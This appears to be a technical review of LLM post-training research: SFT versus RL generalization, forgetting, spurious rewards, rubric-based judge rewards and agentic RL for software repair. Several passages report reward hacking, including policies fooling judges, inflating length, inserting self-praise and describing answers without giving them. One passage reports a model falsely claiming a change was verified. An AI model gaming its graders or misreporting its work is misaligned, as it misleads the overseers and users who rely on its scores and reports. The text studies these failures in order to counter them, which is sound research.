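If every training prompt states the same rule, a model can reach a low loss while ignoring that rule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Their models learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts renamed these 1 to 4. Lin and colleagues also built a fake version, in which the prompt asked for numbers but the software accepted only the old words. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved none of the real renamed puzzles and 93 percent of the fake ones, so it could still play but ignored the new instruction.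 In the card game, the explanation held for a Llama model but not for Qwen, which solved only 1 percent of the fake version.

They then varied the prompts during training, for example by giving the four commands random names in each Sokoban example. They also tried demonstrations with written-out reasoning. These are Qwen's success rates in percent:

| Training | Sokoban, original commands | Sokoban, numbered commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, original rule | Cards, 11–12–13 rule |
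|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 6 |
| With varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 7 |
| With reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 86 |
| With both | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed commands but barely helped with the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. That rule also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training, and only the demonstrations with reasoning helped with it.

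Lin and colleagues generated the reasoning with Qwen3-8B after training it with RL on each task. Their result shows that SFT can pass on a skill learned through RL, so the comparison should include the resources used for that RL. SFT and RL used the same tasks and starting models, but different amounts of data and compute. The RL baseline was sometimes weak. For example, the Llama model reached only 43 percent on the original Sokoban task.

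### Longer training and better demonstrations

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, kept the ordinary SFT loss and varied the length of training, the data and the model. They trained on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, a larger model that had gone through RL. After one pass over the data, the models had improved a lot at mathematics but had improved little or got worse at other tasks, as earlier studies had reported.

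With more passes, scores on the other tasks recovered. Qwen3-8B-Base's score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, fell from 54.8 to 45.8 after one pass and reached 56.6 after eight. Even its accuracy on MATH dropped from 76.8 to 44.4 percent early in training before rising to 90.1. At that low point the average answer was about 24,000 tokens long, close to the limit of 32,768, so many answers were probably cut off. A short training run can therefore make SFT look worse than it is.

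The quality of the demonstrations mattered as well. Training on the long mathematics solutions raised Qwen3-14B-Base's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 37.5 to 55.1 percent. Training on short human solutions to the same problems, from the NuminaMath collection, lowered it to 20.4 percent. Dynamic Fine-Tuning had shown its large advantage over SFT on NuminaMath solutions. Long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the same model's AIME score from 14.7 to 41.7 percent, although the game teaches little mathematics beyond trying, checking and backtracking. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained nothing on AIME from the long mathematics solutions.

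Training on long reasoning also made the models less safe. The share of harmful requests that Qwen3-14B-Base fulfilled rose from 20.0 to 53.7 percent, but only to 23.3 percent when Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning from the demonstrations and kept the final solutions. In its reasoning, the trained model often described a harmful request as educational and then answered it.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same base model, questions, batch size and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, but results on general abilities were mixed. Total compute differed, and only the SFT model learned from a larger model's solutions.

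### Matching the number of answers

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointed to another imbalance, which is that RL usually trains on many answers per question and SFT on one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other areas, such as science and planning. RL with eight answers per question raised its average score on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per question did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on the twelve benchmarks.

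They then enlarged the SFT dataset in steps:

- **Same solvable questions.** Keeping one correct answer to each question that the RL run had solved at least once gave about 10,000 examples. General reasoning improved even though the dataset had shrunk.
- **Same number of correct answers.** About 39,000 examples brought SFT close to RL.
- **Same total number of answers.** Adding about 98,000 wrong answers brought the total to 138,000, and SFT matched RL.

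The gain from dropping unsolved questions fits an idea in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which narrows the generalization gap between SFT and RL in vision-language models by filtering the SFT data. GRPO in effect skips questions that the model always or never solves.

The last step is surprising because about seven in ten demonstrations now ended in a wrong answer, and the model imitated them all. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions still contain useful steps. Larger datasets also included more of the rare solution methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often on other tasks.

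The source of the answers mattered too. With one answer per question, training on answers from the RL-trained version of the same model produced better general reasoning than training on answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. With all 138,000 answers, a mix of 90 percent from the RL-trained model and 10 percent from Qwen3-14B did better than RL. This comparison matches the number of answers but does not account for training the model that wrote most of them.

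Some of the general score may also reflect formatting. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question, the model scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where random guessing would score about 10. The model probably often failed to state its choice in a format the grader could parse.

### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can also make it lose unrelated skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with either SFT or RL (GRPO without a KL penalty), and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting, since stronger updates usually increase both. Scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task with RL, but they fell with SFT, most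 sharply in the mathematics experiment.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from the original model $\pi_0$ on prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

This divergence averages over the original model's answers, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the current model's. Developers can measure the divergence without data from old tasks. A quadratic function of it explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

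Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea further with a small network that labelled handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many labellings were equally accurate. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. The divergence now explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change explained 34 to 58 percent, depending on the measure. They also calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's outputs. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL, so SFT itself was not the cause.

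The three-answer example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C, shows why RL tends to stay close to the starting model. If B and C are both correct, the nearest policy that is always correct keeps their ratio, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and has a divergence of 0.92. Training on a demonstrator who always writes C moves the model to a divergence of 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised policy gradient reaches the nearest correct policy. Their theorem measures divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, although both directions predicted it well in the digit experiment.

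Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and penalises wrong ones, and either difference could explain why it causes less forgetting. Song Lai and colleagues had attributed this to the penalties in July 2025. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two separately on the chemistry task and found that training on the model's own answers made the difference. GRPO caused little forgetting, and so did a version of REINFORCE that ignores wrong answers. SFT caused much more, as did SimPO, a preference method that penalises wrong answers written by another model.

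Howard Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion in October 2025 and found that samples from a slightly older version of the model also work. Keeping a model close to the original is less useful as a general remedy. When Lin and colleagues added a KL penalty to SFT, their models followed changed instructions better, but varied prompts helped more. The relationship between divergence and forgetting has not been tested on the largest models, and Shenfeld and colleagues do not know what causes it.

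### Does RL add ability or sharpen it?

RL can only reward answers that the model samples, so it may just make existing abilities more reliable. Researchers test this with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a question is correct, averaged over questions. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimate for one question is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

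Suppose a base model solves one question half the time and another 1 percent of the time, and RL raises the first success rate to 95 percent but lowers the second to zero. Averaged over the two questions, pass@1 rises from 25.5 to 47.5 percent, while pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 percent.

Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 on several model families, tested in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the RL-trained models' solutions. Contrary to the usual ranking of RL above SFT, Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable, while imitating a stronger model can add new ones.

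The policy gradient favours answers that are already common. When B and C are both correct, the expected push is +0.18 on B's logit and +0.06 on C's, so B's lead over C grows. Huang and colleagues found that other solution methods became hard to elicit late in RL, even when the prompt asked for them. SFT can also narrow a model's range, as when eight-attempt scores fell after fine-tuning on NuminaMath.

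One of several objections to Yue and colleagues' conclusion is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if the reasoning was also correct, and by that measure RLVR did extend the base model's ability.

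Another possibility is that the RL runs were too short or too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that its starting model had failed on every attempt. Yiyou Sun and colleagues found that RL-trained models could combine learned skills in new ways but remained weak on problems that needed a fundamentally different approach.

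No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a model lacks an ability. After 256 failures, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent. A softmax model gives every possible answer some probability, so with unlimited attempts pass@$k$ would approach 100 percent for any question. RL is useful in practice if it makes solutions common enough to use when they were previously too rare to find by sampling, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it sometimes does.

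### Spurious rewards

The strongest evidence that RL can draw out existing behaviour comes from experiments with rewards that contain no information. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

With random rewards, the average advantage is zero for every answer, so the gain must come from elsewhere in the algorithm. Shao and colleagues traced it to PPO-style clipping, which lets the probabilities of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones. Before RL, this model wrote Python code, without running it, for about 65 percent of the problems, and those answers were more accurate than the rest. Random rewards raised that share above 90 percent. Llama and OLMo models lacked this helpful behavior and gained little or nothing from random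 rewards.

Qwen models may also have been trained on the test questions. When Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH question, it completed more than half of the questions word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only training with correct rewards improved performance.

A gain by a Qwen model on MATH is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. Experimenters also need to run a comparison with random rewards and test a second model family. This problem also affects the dispute over SFT, because Hou and colleagues used only Qwen models, although they tested them on many tasks besides mathematics.

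### Three variables

These comparisons between SFT and RL usually changed whose outputs the model trained on, how failures counted, and how much data it used, all at the same time.

| Comparison | Whose outputs (SFT / RL) | Failures (SFT / RL) | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | An expert's / the model's own | Absent / penalised | Equal compute, so more training tokens for SFT |
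| Lin and colleagues, with reasoning | An RL-trained model's / the model's own | Discarded / penalised | Not matched |
| Ren and colleagues, against GRPO | A larger model's / the model's own | Discarded / penalised | Same questions and number of updates |
| Hou and colleagues, largest dataset | An RL-trained copy's and a larger model's / the model's own | Imitated / penalised | Same number of answers |

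In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, training on the model's own outputs reduced forgetting whether or not failed outputs counted in training. This training doesn't require a reward for the final answer, since a teacher model can score the outputs instead. Hou and colleagues' comparison of sources of training outputs suggests that outputs close to the model's own also help with new tasks, though a small share from other sources adds useful variety.

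Penalising wrong answers made little difference to forgetting, but it can matter for learning. Jiang and colleagues describe work in which penalties alone, with no reward for correct answers, often matched ordinary RL in reasoning. The probability taken from wrong answers goes to other plausible answers, so the model keeps more variety. Hou and colleagues did the opposite, and got an improvement by imitating wrong answers. Researchers therefore have to report whether they discarded, imitated or penalised failures.

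The numbers of questions, answers and passes have different effects. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 examples seen eight times with 20,000 seen once, using the same batch size and number of updates. Training on the smaller set gave a score of 61.7 percent on AIME, compared with 48.0 percent for the larger set. Eight passes over all 20,000, with larger batches, gave 66.0 percent, so more varied examples still helped once the model had seen each one often enough.

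## Rubrics and model judges as graders, from 2025

Medical advice, research reports and most kinds of writing have no answer key, so a verifier can't grade them. A reward model trained on preferences can, but its single score doesn't show which qualities of the answer produced it. Since 2025, many developers have used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for answers to one prompt. A judge, usually a general-purpose language model, marks each answer against the list, and software turns the marks into a reward.

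Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built such rewards for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions:

1. A strong model reads the question and a reference answer and writes a rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average.
2. It labels each criterion essential, important or optional, or marks it as a pitfall to avoid. These labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
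3. The policy writes 16 answers, and the judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earned, where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise:

$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

GRPO then compares the 16 rewards as usual. With a single criterion that a program can check, this is RLVR.

Under the guidelines in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), each criterion should test one thing and include the facts the judge needs. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" doesn't give the judge the necessary fact because it leaves out Ottawa.

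In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. This version did better overall in Gunjal and colleagues' tests, though the single rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria. Finer rating scales also produce fewer ties, and a group of tied answers gives GRPO no training signal. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), ratings from 0 to 10 produced better policies than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons.

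### Four criteria and a disqualifying fault

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old baby has a temperature of 39 °C. Under the rubric, an answer earns credit for telling the parent to get medical care immediately (weight 1.0), listing warning signs (0.7), advising continued feeding (0.3) and explaining how to take a temperature (0.3). The rubric also includes one fault, recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for children. The table compares a penalty of 0.9 for this fault with setting the reward to zero.

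| Answer | Criteria met | Aspirin | Reward with penalty | Reward with disqualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says only to get medical care now | First | No | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Detailed, but omits urgent care | Other three | No | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Detailed, but recommends aspirin | All four | Yes | 0.61 | 0 |

With the penalty, the most dangerous answer earns the highest reward, and GRPO makes it more likely. The short, safe answer falls below the group's mean of 0.54 and becomes less likely. Disqualification corrects both problems, but the answer that omits urgent care still scores higher than the one that only recommends urgent care. The developer would need another rule for that omission.

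### Rubrics against other rewards

Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They tested the trained models on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts. In all the rubric runs, the judge gave one overall rating.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | HealthBench score |
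|---|---|
| The prompt only | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8 |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. However, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain may reflect its scoring biases. In a separate experiment, the best rubric method beat the plain rating by up to 31 percent on HealthBench but only 7 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key.

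In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) added a preference-trained reward model to the comparison. They used each reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on the same prompts. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model did the judging.

| Reward | IFEval (checkable instructions) | WritingBench |
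|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Preference-trained reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Judge's overall score | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Averaged over these two benchmarks and a third, the policy trained with the reward model scored 44.2, the one trained with the rubric 47.2 and the one trained with the full combination 49.9. The rubric led because of its results on instruction following, while the reward model did slightly better on writing. The reward model had only 8 billion parameters, so the larger models behind the rubric may explain part of the difference. On RewardBench 2, the reward model scored higher (84.1) than the judge's overall score (80.0) and the rubric (77.0), so a higher benchmark score again didn't mean a better policy.

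### How far judges agree with experts

Experts often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, which limits how well any judge can match them. Researchers usually report agreement as an F1 score, which balances wrongly credited criteria against missed ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against physicians on HealthBench, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the topic. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), newer judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 on 52 cases where agreement among the physicians was 0.728.

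Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared model judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each field. Three frontier models and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored between 0.79 and 0.81, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. This seemingly small gap had large effects once a policy trained against the judge.

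### Judges that give credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited to the policy that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise. Measuring agreement on a fixed set of answers can't show how a judge's errors grow during training.

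In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly credited an answer, the answer met only one part of a compound criterion. In another third, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the rest, the answer was merely on a related topic. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in early experiments, where the policy sometimes described the answer it would give without giving it.

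A better judge reduces these errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score stayed near its peak to the end. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reason before giving a verdict train better policies than judges that don't, as measured by a stronger judge. With enough training, though, even Llama-3.1-8B learned to produce outputs that fooled GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. Reasoning also takes up much of the compute in each RL step, because the strongest judges repeatedly generate long critiques (*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 2026).

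Cheap judges can work well. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 12 different judges on medical, legal and financial tasks and had three frontier models score the results. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, scored on average within 1 point of those trained with the best judge, and Gemma's grading cost about one-eightieth as much as the frontier models'. Agreement with the frontier models helped identify very weak judges but didn't reliably rank the rest. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, yet the policy trained with it scored 0.37 on HealthBench, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok. The frontier models also graded with rubrics, so the experiment couldn't detect harm that the rubrics didn't cover.

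Code can replace a model judge for requirements such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, but it can't check whether a medical claim is true. In an experiment by Weng and colleagues, code checks raised the IFEval score by 3.5 points.

### Judges with tastes of their own

Judges also reward features that no criterion mentions, such as length. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each of five judges, using identical rubrics. HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. Answer length varied much more. Before training, 4 percent of answers reached a cap of about 4,000 characters. After training, the share was 16 percent with a small Gemini model as judge, 43 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 97 percent with GPT-OSS-120B, which had matched experts well in Mahmoud and colleagues' test. With GPT-4o-mini, a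 length penalty cut the share to 0.2 percent and the policy's score rose slightly.

Judges can also favour flattery, agreement with the user and confident claims that an answer is correct. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of such biases by deliberately adding a bonus of 0.5 for one feature per run, such as certain words or self-praise, and tracking the score without the bonus separately. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the favoured words at step 116 and self-praise at step 478. Exploitation started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Training with the self-praise bonus on HealthBench prompts lowered the model's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training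 without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

Combining judges with different preferences can help if the answers they disagree on most are removed. Liu and colleagues trained a policy on the average of ratings from a Gemini and a DeepSeek model. It scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 of policies trained with each judge alone. When they also removed the roughly 5 percent of answers on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. GPT-4o-mini graded all these policies, so the test could miss preferences that it shares with the training judges.

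Comparing two judges can't reveal an error that both make, and the risk of shared errors is greatest when a model grades itself. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3 8B fell below its starting score when it served as its own judge, even though its judgments had an F1 score of about 0.76 when measured against those of the frontier models. A judge used for testing should therefore come from a different model family than both the policy and the training judge.

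### Rubrics that leave things out

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it is given. Mahmoud and colleagues asked three frontier models to compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge against the original model. The frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted content. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a stock disclaimer can satisfy a criterion such as advising the user to consult a doctor.

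In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes much of this drop to the weighted sum used as the reward. Even before training, adding the name of a relevant item to an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

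The proposed remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria and avoids a named failure. This raised the second score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model. Having the judge rate the answer against the whole original list did about as well, at 36.7, while halving the length limit gave only 27.1. Grouping can also leave an answer with no reward. In the fever example, joining urgent care and warning signs would cut the second answer's reward from 0.57 to 0.26, but it would cut the first answer's to zero. The problem also depends on the domain, since the weighted sum improved the corresponding score for writing by 16.0 points.

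Developers can add criteria that penalize known exploits. Yun He and colleagues proposed this after their policies wrote long evaluations of their own work to get higher scores from the judge. The evidence that negative criteria help in general is weak. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2, with or without pitfall criteria, possibly because the model that wrote them couldn't predict the policy's likely mistakes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding criteria for named failures raised the score by 2.3 points, which is within the uncertainty of three runs.

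Other methods change the rubric during training. Once every answer in a group meets a criterion, that criterion no longer affects the advantages. *RARE* (2026) replaces such criteria, and *DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics for research reports. In *EvoRubric* (2026), replacing fixed model-written criteria with expert ones raised the score from 38.89 to 41.83, and revising the expert criteria during training raised it to 44.64. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training.

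In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. Without dropout, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave a medical policy scores that climbed to 72 percent, while the score from a stronger Claude judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The peaks barely changed, and the science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but the peak can't be identified from the training judge's score. Yang and colleagues found it by having the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much, grade the policy every 20 steps.

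## Agentic reinforcement learning over many turns

Most of the graders described so far score one answer to one prompt. An agent that repairs software has to find the relevant files, change them and run the program, and each step depends on what the previous one revealed, but the grader often scores only the final result.

### A partially observed problem

Zhang and colleagues call the agentic setting a partially observable Markov decision process and compare it with the one-step problem of single-turn RL:

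| | Single-turn RL | Agentic RL |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | $s_t$, the full condition of the environment at step $t$ |
| What the model sees | The whole state | An observation $o_t=O(s_t)$ |
| Action | Text | Text or a tool call |
| What follows | The episode ends | A new state, $s_{t+1}\sim P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ |
| Reward | $r(a)$, once | $R(s_t,a_t)$, often zero until the end |
| Objective | $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$ | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\big]$ |

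In software repair, the state includes every file and running process, but the model receives only the output of its commands. Its input therefore has to include the whole transcript so far, because the latest output doesn't repeat what a command printed ten steps earlier.

Some actions are useful only for the information they provide. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to send account statements to clients according to company policy. The policy was in an email and set a minimum balance. The untrained model never opened the inbox and sent a statement to a client whose balance was below the minimum. After RL on other office tasks, the model read the email first and sent only the correct statement.

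The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward at the hundredth step counts for 0.37 of its full value, so a quick success is worth more than a slow one. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses no discount and gives each trajectory one score between 0 and 1.

### One software-repair episode

In the training run described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on an open model, a software-repair episode goes roughly as follows:

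1. **Reset.** The software starts a container, an isolated workspace that holds the repository with the bug still in it. The model receives a description of the problem.
2. **Read.** The model writes a tool call, such as a search for the function that the description mentions.
3. **Observe.** The harness, which is the program that connects the model to its tools, runs the call and adds the output to the transcript.
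4. **Act.** The model edits files, runs the code and reads the results, for as many turns as it needs or the harness allows.
5. **Submit.** The harness extracts the patch, a record of every change to the files.
6. **Test.** The software runs tests that the model has not seen.
7. **Reward.** The attempt earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.
8. **Update.** GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem and adjusts the weights.

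Some of Mehta and Chen's hidden tests fail on the original code and should pass after the repair, while the others already pass and should keep passing. The tests run in a fresh sandbox, so nothing the agent installed or left running can affect them.

Two attempts at a benchmark task show what such a reward can teach. The task was to make a chat program read a setting from a new entry in a server's reply. The model without RL training looked up the entry through a constant in the program's library, ran the existing tests and reported that the change was verified. But the constant held an older name for the entry, and none of the existing tests covered the new one, so the hidden tests failed. The RL-trained model first wrote the same code, but then wrote a temporary test, whose failure led it to the mistake.

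A successful attempt's advantage applies to everything the model wrote in it, useful or not. Over many groups of attempts, though, those in which the model writes a good test of its own pass more often, so the updates make the model more likely to write one. On the benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2, the share of attempts in which the model created a test or scratch file rose from 14.3 to 32.6 percent.

### Masking tool output

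Only some of the text in a transcript comes from the model. Xi and colleagues' policy gradient therefore sums over the model's actions $a_k$ alone. With $h_k$ for the transcript before action $k$, it is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(\tau)\sum_k\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid h_k)\Big]$$

The probabilities of the environment's replies drop out of the policy gradient, as in the derivation of REINFORCE. But the transcript is one sequence of tokens, and the network computes a probability for each, including those in the tool output. The training software therefore has to multiply each token's loss by a mask, which is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for the rest.

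Without the mask, training on a successful attempt would make the model more likely to write the error messages it had read. The model could learn to invent a tool's reply instead of waiting for it. Tool output can also be much longer than the actions. If the model writes 300 tokens and a test log adds 5,000, about 94 percent of the terms in an unmasked loss would come from the log.

Masked text stays in the context, so the model still learns to use it. If an attempt succeeds because the model reacted correctly to an error message, the update makes that reaction more likely after similar messages.

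### Timeouts, crashes and full contexts

Some episodes end because they run out of time, turns or context. Developers can give such an episode zero reward, leave it out of the update or grade whatever the agent achieved. Zero reward teaches the agent to finish in time, but it also penalises good work when a server was slow. Leaving the episode out avoids that problem, but the agent is never penalised for acting aimlessly until the time limit.

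Mehta and Chen allowed 250 turns and five hours for software tasks, and 200 turns and three hours for office tasks. Both kinds of task had a context limit of about 258,000 tokens. In the office run, an attempt's outcome counted half as much as usual if the harness had to end the attempt.

They also gave some turns their own advantage. If a turn hit its limit of 32,768 tokens before it was complete, it received $\min(A,0)-0.1$, where $A$ is the advantage of the whole attempt. A cut-off turn therefore gets −0.1 in an attempt with an advantage of +0.5, and −0.4 in an attempt with an advantage of −0.3. This prevents a successful attempt from reinforcing an overlong turn. Near the context limit, the harness sent the model a notice to wrap up, and later in training, a turn in which the model ignored this notice received $\min(A,0)-0.2$.

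Responsibility for crashes is harder to assign, because the agent may not have caused them. In the *Nemotron 3 Super* run, the containers shared memory and processes with the host machine, so an agent that tried to stop its own programs could also stop the training software. NVIDIA blocked such commands and had the harness return an error message and a safer alternative. Another program stopped processes that used too much memory but kept the agent's terminal session open. In both cases, the agent could read what went wrong and continue.

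Other crashes come from the environment itself. Xi and colleagues had to fix memory leaks in two of their environments that had made long training runs unstable. They also reset the simulated websites after every episode. Otherwise one attempt could change a website before the next attempt used it, and a comparison of the two would partly reflect their different starting points.

Long tool output can fill the context by itself. Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, a report from the data company Scale, that one long database reply can use half of the available space. They shortened tool outputs and limited the number of steps. But when the harness shortens an output, it may cut the line that the agent needs, and the agent then gets a low reward for missing it.

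### Why rewards at the end become rare

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task with probability $p^n$:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 86% | 61% | 22% |

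An error rate that is tolerable in a short task can make a long one nearly impossible. It can also remove the training signal, because GRPO has no difference in rewards to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. With a 98 percent success rate per step, about 10 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain no success when the task takes 100 steps, and 96 percent contain none when it takes 300.

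Real mistakes are not independent, and many can be repaired. If an agent notices and fixes half of its mistakes, a step that succeeds 98 percent of the time is as good as one that succeeds 99 percent of the time, and success over 100 steps rises from 13 to 37 percent. This is one reason agents benefit so much from checking their own work. But an agent may also misunderstand some tasks and fail them every time. Its average success rate can then be acceptable even though many groups of attempts contain no success.

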